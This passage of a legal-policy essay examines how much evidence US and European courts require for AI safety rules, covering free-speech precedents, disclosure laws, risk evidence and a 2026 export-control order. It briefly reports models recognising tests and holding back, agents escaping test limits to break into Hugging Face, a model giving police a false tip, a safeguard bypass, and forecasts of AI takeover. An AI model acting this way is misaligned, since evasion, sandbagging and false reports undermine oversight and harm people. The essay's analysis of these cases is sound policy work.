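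In *United States v. Progressive*, Judge Robert Warren banned publication of the article. He did not think it would let anyone build a hydrogen bomb at home, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He reasoned that a wrongful ban would seriously damage free speech, while wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In Kaplan's terms, he treated H as almost unlimited, so a small probability was enough to justify the ban.

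In September 1979, before an appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. No country is known to have used the article to build a hydrogen bomb, though one that had would be unlikely to admit it.

Mark and Scher conclude that classifying AI research would be a prior restraint of this kind, and that speculative risks, even existential ones, may not justify it. They contrast AI with nuclear weapons, whose destructive power the government could prove. That evidence showed how bad a nuclear war would be, but Warren had much weaker evidence on whether this article would make one more likely. Officials who want to ban a paper on removing a model's safeguards would have the same gap in their evidence, even if they had proved the model was dangerous.

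Mark and Scher think a licensing system, in which developers need approval before releasing a model, would have a better chance in court. Courts accept licences for speech if the law provides clear criteria, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if officials bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher also want developers to demonstrate safety before release, as drug companies do. A system that refused a licence whenever the developer's proof fell short would put the burden on the developer, so it could fail the last condition. The proposal could avoid this problem if courts decided that releasing a model is not speech, or that the licence has nothing to do with what the model expresses.

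### Four tests of a legislature's evidence

Most AI safety laws would not ban publication outright. When they still burden speech, judges must decide how much evidence legislators needed, and four Supreme Court cases give different answers.

In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast channels, predicting that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and fail. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1994) because the rule did not depend on what the stations said. Four justices wrote that judges must check that Congress "has drawn reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". The Court sent the case back for more facts, and in 1997 it upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress's prediction was reasonable and did not require proof that it was right.

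*Turner* helps a government facing a new risk because it lets legislators rely on forecasts. But the forecast in that case extended a trend that was already visible, since hundreds of stations had reported that cable companies had dropped or refused to carry them. Legislators could similarly cite AI models that have broken into databases. The main dispute would then be whether those break-ins reasonably support a prediction of a disaster with more than 50 deaths.

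*Nixon v. Shrink Missouri Government PAC* (2000) concerned limits on donations to political candidates. Missouri had little evidence of corruption, mainly a state senator's sworn statement, some newspaper reports and a referendum in which 74 per cent of voters had supported limits. The Court accepted this evidence because the idea that large donations can corrupt politicians was neither new nor implausible. It said the amount of evidence needed "will vary up or down with the novelty and plausibility of the justification raised".

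Under *Shrink Missouri*, a state needs more evidence when the risk it cites is novel and less as the risk becomes more plausible. A state could defend limits on AI help with hacking fairly easily, since hacking is familiar and models demonstrably do it. It would need more evidence to defend a law based on the fear that a model will escape human control. A legislator could object that novelty is a poor guide to danger, because the first disaster from any new technology is novel.

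*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the hardest precedent for supporters of AI rules. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, citing psychological studies that linked the games to aggression. The Court applied strict scrutiny and struck the law down 7–2 because California could not show a "direct causal link" between the games and harm to children. The studies showed only correlations, most of them small, and found similar effects from cartoons. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that because the state bore the risk of uncertainty, "ambiguous proof will not suffice". He refused to apply the more lenient *Turner* test because the law restricted games based on their content.

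If judges applied *Brown* literally, no law aimed at an unprecedented AI catastrophe could survive review, since nobody can show that something has caused an event that has not happened. One reason to apply it less literally is that the absence of an AI catastrophe is weaker evidence against the risk than the research on violent games was against a large effect, for the statistical reasons given earlier. Millions of children were already playing those games, so researchers had a fair chance to find a large effect and did not.

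In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Court unanimously upheld a law that would ban the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Congress feared China could obtain data on 170 million American users. TikTok argued China was unlikely to use the app to collect their data. The justices applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted Congress's prediction, quoting *Turner*'s statement that lawmakers must forecast events even where "complete empirical support may be unavailable". They said they had relied only on the public record, not on the government's secret evidence.

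This ruling is the most useful of the four to a government that wants to act on an unprecedented risk, because Congress did not have to wait for the harm to occur. But the justices had evidence that China had long collected data on Americans and could legally compel its companies to help, and they stressed that their ruling was narrow. A developer could argue that an AI model has no comparable history or hostile government behind it.

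Mark and Scher rely on a fifth case, *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Court let the government forbid Americans to teach peaceful dispute resolution to two foreign groups that it had designated as terrorist organisations. The government did not have to prove that either group was planning an imminent attack on the United States. Mark and Scher infer that courts may accept a speculative future harm as a reason to restrict the release of AI models. Their inference goes further than the case, because both groups had already killed many people and the justices were predicting how those groups would use extra help.

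### Property and the right to compute

The federal Constitution offers little protection to people who want to own or use computers without restriction. The government may have to pay compensation if it seizes chips or makes them worthless, but it needs little evidence to justify its action. As in *Jacobson*, a legislature can choose between competing expert views.

Montana changed this for its own officials in 2025. Its Right to Compute Act requires government restrictions on "the ability to privately own or make use of computational resources for lawful purposes" to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". "Computational resources" is broad enough to cover almost any hardware or software that processes information. The compelling interests listed in the act include stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes and dealing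 with nuisances caused by data centres. The act also requires companies to adopt a risk management policy when AI controls critical infrastructure, such as a power plant.

Montana's act in effect subjects limits on computer use to strict scrutiny, where federal law applies rational-basis review. The word "demonstrably" in the act makes it harder for officials to rely on a forecast alone. A limit on computing power would therefore need much more evidence in Montana than elsewhere. It is less clear whether a duty to report large training runs "restricts" anyone's use of a computer.

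Montana's statute cannot stop Congress from regulating computing, and the state's legislators can amend or repeal it by an ordinary vote. The American Legislative Exchange Council, which drafts model bills for conservative state legislators, has adopted a version for use in other states, and Ohio legislators have introduced a similar bill. New Hampshire lawmakers have proposed putting the right in the state constitution, which would make it much harder to remove.

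### Inspections and forced disclosure

Privacy law sets separate evidence requirements for AI rules that allow inspections and those that compel disclosure. The Fourth Amendment normally requires officials to get a warrant based on probable cause before a search. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a housing case, the Supreme Court relaxed the probable cause standard for safety inspections. An inspector can get a warrant using facts about a whole area, such as the age of its buildings, without evidence that a particular flat is dangerous.

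Inspectors need no warrant in a few "closely regulated" industries. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because it found that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant risk to the public. If a developer refused to open its records to the FRONTIER Act's inspectors, the government might have to either prove that frontier AI is inherently dangerous or let a neutral official review the demand first.

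Disclosure rules can also infringe the right not to speak. The government needs little justification to make businesses publish purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, but the Supreme Court wrote in *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (2018) that the harm such a rule addresses must be "potentially real not purely hypothetical". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit temporarily blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they define categories such as hate speech and extremism, because the reports would force them to take positions on contested subjects. An AI developer could object on similar grounds to publishing its assessment of catastrophic risk. The state would answer that it is only requiring the company to describe its own safety practices.

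When disclosure could discourage people from joining or supporting a group, the evidence must also show that officials need the information. California required tens of thousands of charities to send it the names of their major donors, supposedly to detect fraud. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down the requirement, partly because investigators had rarely used the lists. A rule requiring the collection of records on every customer of a cloud provider would be vulnerable if officials could not say how they had used them.

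### The test case in Minnesota

In May 2026 Minnesota banned AI "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude image. Companies face penalties of up to $500,000. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the image generator Grok Imagine, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect.

This law responds to harm that has already occurred. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026), legislators heard from three women whose trusted acquaintance had made fake pornographic images of them and dozens of others. Legislators also received an estimate that one social media site's AI tool had produced 3 million realistic sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. In its complaint, quoted by MPR News (2026), X.AI concedes that the state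 "likely has a compelling interest" in preventing such images.

The parties are therefore arguing mainly about whether the law restricts speech and whether it goes too far. xAI says that the law also covers satire and consensual images, and that it punishes companies even when they have safeguards. It argues that the state could rely on existing laws against sharing nonconsensual images. Minnesota replies that those laws apply only after the damage is done, and that it is regulating a tool, not speech. The claim that it is regulating a tool is open to doubt, because whether a tool breaks the law depends on what its images depict. If courts accepted that claim, other states could use it to defend limits on what AI models can do.

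No court has ruled on these arguments yet. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, but he did not decide the First Amendment question (eWeek, *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*). On 2 October, the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI appeals (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Its one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny, *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals*, 2026). Judges usually consider a company's chance of winning before granting such an order, so the suspension may be a good sign for xAI, but it sets no precedent on AI and speech. The appeal was still under review in early November, and Kosseff thinks it may settle what a company must know about its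 users' conduct before a state can hold it liable (*Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, 2026).

### Proportionality in Europe

European judges apply proportionality, the test from the Czech vaccination case, to speech, property and privacy. A restriction must have a legitimate aim, help to achieve it, go no further than necessary and not impose a burden out of proportion to its benefit. An AI company in Europe would therefore gain less by presenting a property claim as a speech claim. Judges still apply the test more strictly to some rights than to others. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a law that made telecoms companies store data on almost everyone's calls and messages, because it covered people with no connection to serious crime. The court gives legislators more freedom when they regulate business.

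EU law also allows restrictions based on risks that are not fully proved. In 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed, for fear that it would make human infections harder to treat. Its own scientific committee had advised that the evidence did not justify a ban. In *Pfizer Animal Health v. Council* (2002), an EU court upheld the ban. It held that officials could act before the risk was fully proved, but they needed a serious scientific assessment and could not act on a purely hypothetical risk.

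The EU's AI Act partly reverses the burden of proof for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The developer can then present evidence that its model does not. The resulting duties are mostly to test the model, reduce risks and report serious incidents, so a mistaken presumption does far less harm than a mistaken ban.

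The European Court of Human Rights is less hostile to prior restraint than American courts, but it examines such orders very carefully. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), British judges had stopped two newspapers from reporting allegations in *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former intelligence officer. The Court accepted the ban until the book came out in the United States in July 1987, but ruled that keeping it in place afterward violated the newspapers' freedom of expression because the information was no longer secret. Under that reasoning, a ban on publishing a model's weights would be hard to justify once copies were circulating abroad.

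## What the evidence of frontier AI risk can and cannot prove

A government defending an AI rule in court, under strict scrutiny in America or proportionality in Europe, has to give the judge some evidence of danger. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so that evidence is indirect and consists of test results, experiments, smaller incidents, developers' statements, forecasts and theoretical arguments.

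### Capability tests

A capability test measures what a model can do when asked. METR, a non-profit, gives models software tasks and rates each task by how long a human programmer needs to complete it. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2023, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks in February 2026. Newer models have done better.

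A successful test is good proof that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a practice network, a judge could find by clear and convincing evidence that it can break into networks of that kind. The judge would still not know how many users would try to use the model this way, or how well real defenders would respond.

A test in which a model fails to show a dangerous ability proves much less than one in which it succeeds. The testers may have given poor instructions, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from ordinary use, and asked which were which. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored an AUC of 0.83, against 0.92 for humans. Given one test and one ordinary conversation, it would pick out the test 83 per cent of the time. A model that behaves well only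 when it detects a test would pass a safety evaluation but might behave differently in use.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, but she says it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests. This matters most where a developer must prove that its model is safe, because the developer then depends on clean results.

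### Experiments with novices

Testing a model alone can't show how much it would help a person. Researchers therefore run controlled trials that compare novices using a model with novices who have only the internet. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing plans for acquiring a biological weapon. People who used Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored an average of 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for those with only the internet.

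That summer the research group Active Site ran a larger trial of practical work, in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people randomly assigned to use AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 assigned to work without them. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but no difference was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that people with AI models were 1.4 times as likely to succeed, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

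A scientist would normally report that the trial found no proven effect, but a court applying a standard of proof might reach a different conclusion. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the interval implies about an 85 per cent chance that the models helped at all. That is above the 75 per cent that federal judges, on average, associated with clear and convincing evidence. The same interval implies only about a 13 per cent chance that the models at least doubled a novice's success. An official could therefore meet the clear and convincing standard if the statute required proof of some help, but fail even the lower preponderance standard if it required proof of a doubling.

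Neither trial is conclusive. Anthropic's groups were tiny, and writing a good plan does not show that someone could build a working weapon. Only nine people finished Active Site's core tasks, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. Both trials also tested mid-2025 models, which developers have since replaced.

### Incidents

In July 2026 several OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, got past the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. In a letter published by the House of Commons (2026), a British committee chair asked ministers what rules required companies to report such events. Anthropic has also disclosed that Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*. In November 2025 the company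 reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

Incidents are the easiest evidence for a court to handle, because they are past events that witnesses and computer logs can establish. One proven break-in is enough to refute a claim that a company's agents never escape their limits. Incidents also resemble the overt acts that some states require before committing a patient, and they have the same weakness when used to predict future harm. A break-in at a website may not make an event with more than 50 deaths much more likely.

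The bigger gap is that outsiders rarely know how many tasks a company's agents have done. Ten escapes would be alarming in ten thousand tasks but might justify only better monitoring in ten billion. A developer that monitors its agents closely will also report more incidents than a careless one, so officials who treat a long list of incidents as proof of danger would penalise careful monitoring.

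### Developers' own statements

American courts generally let one side use the other side's own statements against it, and an admission that harms a company's interests is persuasive. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company meets it if it observes or expects its models to improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company told investors in early November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, the company said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" rather than on observation.

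Anthropic's filing is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies selling shares list possible dangers partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, and reporting fast progress is also advertising. A judge could treat the filing as proof of what Anthropic expects, but not as proof that it is right.

A developer also chooses what to disclose. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version of the same document called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor. One of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97, by METR's calculation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have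 crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public wording was defensible, but it left out the uncertainty that mattered most to a regulator.

Reassuring statements need the same scrutiny. Anthropic's February 2026 report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey results provided little evidence about overall risk. Its reasons included the sample size and the framing of the questions.

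### Forecasts

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) then estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, so Greenblatt's forecast may have been less wrong than it looks. Later that month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, warned that AI systems might take over within six to twelve months, according to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026).

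Forecasters disagree most about the worst outcomes. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a median chance of 3 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have strong records on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38 per cent. Under Kaplan's formula, a 3 per cent chance would justify a restriction if the harm were about 32 times as bad as the restriction. At 0.38 per cent, the harm would have to be about 260 times as bad.

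By 2025 the institute could check some of the short-term forecasts. The superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that year at 2.3 per cent, and the specialists had put it at 8.6 per cent. Two companies' models reached it in July. Both groups had underestimated AI's progress, but that does not show whose estimate of extinction risk is more accurate.

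No ordinary track record could settle which forecast of extinction is right. If a forecaster gave a 1 per cent chance to each of a series of unrelated disasters, about 300 would have to fail to happen before the record cast serious doubt on that figure. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges have considered whether an expert's method is testable and how often it errs, so they would have good grounds to exclude an extinction forecast from a trial. Legislators are free to consider such a forecast, and can learn from the disagreement among forecasters how uncertain informed people are.

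### Theoretical arguments

A theoretical argument infers a danger that nobody has observed from general premises about how AI works. Cotra argued from METR's November findings that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

Simplified arithmetic shows how such an argument works. Suppose AI has doubled the speed of research, and each further year's worth of progress, measured at the old pace, doubles it again. The first year's worth takes six months, the next takes three months, the next takes six weeks, and the endless series adds up to twelve months. Suppose instead that each doubling needs twice as much progress as the one before. Every doubling then takes six months, so research keeps speeding up, but its speed does not grow without limit within a year. If a shortage of computing power limits research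 to three times the old speed, the acceleration soon stops.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether anything will slow the process down. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that claim.

Theory can still help a government in court. Under the *Shrink Missouri* test, a government needs less evidence when the danger it claims is plausible, and a sound argument can make a new danger plausible. Theory can also help officials decide which facts to collect. But it can't justify an order against one model, because an argument about AI in general applies equally to every model of the same kind.

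### How much evidence policy needs

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against mass-casualty harms. He wanted regulation to rest on empirical evidence and science. Several members of Congress had urged him to veto it, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such harms.

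That year, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more careful position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard before governments adopt "highly committal" policies, and called for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. This fits Kaplan's formula, because a burdensome measure that is hard to reverse makes C large. But a study of marginal risk goes out of date quickly. Active Site's trial is among the best of its kind, but it cannot show how much risk a model released a year later adds.

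Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that too high a threshold perpetuates inaction, because it also prevents the collection of evidence that could meet it. They argue that developers disclose selectively and that researchers neglect harms that are hard to measure. A clean record can also mislead, since the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. The paper compares recent objections to AI regulation with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper against action on climate change, all of which called for more evidence first. It also points out that five of the Bommasani article's seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not disclose.

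The historical comparison shows that an industry can use calls for evidence to delay regulation, but not that such a call is wrong in a given case. The demand for more evidence about smoking was unreasonable by 1965 because researchers already had good evidence from following large numbers of smokers and counting the deaths. Undisclosed interests are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not refute it.

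Casper and colleagues also ask for less than their criticism might suggest. Their first aim is regulation that helps people find and study risks, and they list 15 goals for it. Their case for acting on limited evidence therefore supports reporting duties much better than it supports a ban on publishing model weights. The two sides disagree less than their rhetoric implies, because Bommasani's group demanded strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and a duty to report incidents is hardly one.

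*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom had commissioned, told legislators in June 2025 that evidence includes prediction, modelling, simulation and adversarial testing, as well as harm that has already happened. It noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage. That is true, but physicists could predict the damage from theories they had tested in thousands of smaller experiments, and no comparable theory connects an AI model's test scores to deaths. The report rightly widens what legislators may consider, but it does not rank the kinds of evidence or endorse any bill, so it leaves open how much weight a simulation should carry against a person's right to publish.

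### The evidence dilemma and extinction probabilities

The International AI Safety Report of January 2025, written by about 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, popularised the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long. The 2026 edition kept the idea and warned that models were getting better at telling tests from real use. It also noted that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons.

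A company may restrict its own product because it "could not rule out" a danger. New Jersey used the same words to confine Kaci Hickox over a possible Ebola infection, and a government that applies them to other people's models puts the burden of proof on the developers. Waiting 21 days settled whether Hickox had Ebola, but a year of waiting on AI mostly produces evidence about models that newer ones have replaced. The choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence is easier when a measure expires on a fixed date or produces evidence itself, since officials can then correct a mistake more easily.

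Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) and related essays that governments should not base policy on extinction probabilities at all. They argue that a reliable probability can come from counting past cases, as with house fires, or from a tested theory, as with eclipses. Neither exists for AI takeover, so they regard the published figures as intuitions expressed as percentages. They add that a government owes the people it restricts reasons they can reasonably accept, which a stranger's guess does not provide.

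An estimate of this kind cannot meet the state's burden of proof. When informed estimates differ by a factor of eight, as in the 2022 forecasting tournament, officials can choose the one that justifies what they already want to do. But a government that refuses to estimate the danger still has to decide whether to act. If it leaves a model alone, it is in effect judging the danger too small to act on, and it has no better data for that judgement than the forecasters had for theirs.

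Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most useful for sorting policies by whether they depend on a particular risk estimate. Suppose credible estimates of a disaster run from one in 10,000 to one in ten. The case for a ban that makes sense only if the risk is above one in 20 depends entirely on which estimate is right. Securing hospital networks is worthwhile anywhere in that range because criminals already attack hospitals without advanced AI, so officials can defend such measures without proving any particular number.

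### Who holds the evidence

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how much outsiders depend on a developer's cooperation. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR worked inside the company for just over eleven weeks with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators. The evaluators held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

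METR found that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration but called that guess substantially uncertain.

Readers can dispute those figures because METR published them, but they can't dispute the evidence Anthropic redacted, which METR described as "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred, and it described the evidence it had to leave out. It also wrote that much of the hidden material had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it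 might have reached a different conclusion.

Anthropic could hardly complain that it had not seen the evidence if officials used METR's conclusion to restrict it. But other developers, and researchers who publish their work, would have no way to test the conclusion if officials used it to restrict them, much like the suspects in the British control order cases.

Legislators have the same difficulty. A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads the company's British and Irish business, refused on 4 December. He broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, however, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that commercial sensitivity might justify keeping the material from the public but not from Parliament.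 Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the company.

Cotra argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that scientists can judge the evaluators as well as the companies. But Anthropic justifies redaction partly on safety grounds. If the danger is that AI research is moving too fast, publishing the details of how one company sped it up could make the danger worse. Disclosing the evidence confidentially to officials avoids that risk, but then independent scientists can't check the officials' conclusions.

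Developers also set the terms of voluntary access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, although it redacted nothing. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, four companies that let METR test their internal models earlier in 2026 had no editorial control over its report but approved which non-public evidence it could include.

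Disclosure laws take some of these choices away from developers. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. They may redact trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. From January 2027, New York will require incident reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test models itself and fine developers that refuse. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed inspectors unredacted records from the largest firms.

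California's law mostly requires summaries of risk assessments, so much of what METR saw would probably stay private under it. The European powers and the American bill would go further by letting officials or inspectors examine the underlying records. Britain has relied on voluntary commitments. In September, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) listed questions on whether testing before release and reporting of serious incidents should become compulsory.

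An incident report takes some of a developer's staff time and perhaps causes some embarrassment. C is therefore small in Kaplan's formula, and a modest probability of learning about a serious danger is enough to justify requiring the report. C is larger when the records contain customers' conversations, because people who have done nothing wrong lose some privacy.

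## Emergency orders against AI models

An order to switch off a model burdens everyone who uses it, so officials need much stronger evidence to issue one than to require incident reports. Congress has not yet passed a law on such orders. When American officials wanted to act against Anthropic in 2026, they relied on export and procurement laws, which Congress wrote for other purposes.

### What Amazon's researchers found

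Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, three days before the Commerce Department's letter. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic says can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a few trusted organisations that defend computer systems, and released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for dangerous hacking help.

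Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed those safeguards. By Anthropic's account, the method amounted to asking the model to read specific code and fix its flaws. Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with Amazon and the government. The company, which wanted the order lifted, says its tests supported its first reply to the directive. It reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that even its own small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

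Amazon's report proved that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but not that doing so gave an attacker anything new. Anthropic had said at launch that every safeguard in the industry has narrow weaknesses of this kind. If that is right, testers will find a narrow jailbreak in a safe model as easily as in a dangerous one, so finding one does not make it more likely that the model is dangerous.

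Officials still had some reason to worry. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities, and someone had got past them within days. Testers had spent thousands of hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. They hadn't found one, but Anthropic expected that someone eventually would. To justify the directive on this ground, the government needed evidence that the Amazon method could be extended to more dangerous tasks.

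Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have since proposed scoring jailbreaks on four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many different attacks it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could find it

Based on Anthropic's test results, the Amazon method would score close to zero on the scale's first criterion. Developers drafted the scale and have an interest in low scores. Even so, officials could use it to explain why one jailbreak justifies a shutdown and another does not.

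### The letter and its legal grounds

US officials restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models with an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, and Monexus's *Anthropic Pulls Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After US Export-Control Order* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to disable the models. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the Commerce Department has often sent such letters to companies selling chip technology to China, and it does not publish them. The public learned the wording only when Bloomberg obtained the letter four days later.

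The Commerce Department relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other requires a finding of "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave this finding some factual basis. But the law firm knew of no precedent for using such a finding to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. The letter also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

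It was also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Although the department could argue that a rival can obtain some of the technology by training its own model on large numbers of answers, its regulations do not treat potential access to technology as a release of that technology.

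### A negotiated ending

The first court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada. It sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the directive, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, although it was the version with stronger safeguards. Withholding it is defensible if officials thought a short list of known users was safer than software controls, but the public had to wait longest for access.

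Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Before Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

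Legion dropped its suit once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no judge decided whether the department had the power it used or whether its evidence was good enough. Foreign customers had no say in the settlement, and some European lawmakers described the American power as a "kill switch".

In the same month, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process was not the best one. Officials do not have to prove anything to make a request, but a company that has just seen a competitor lose its best products may find it hard to refuse.

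### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

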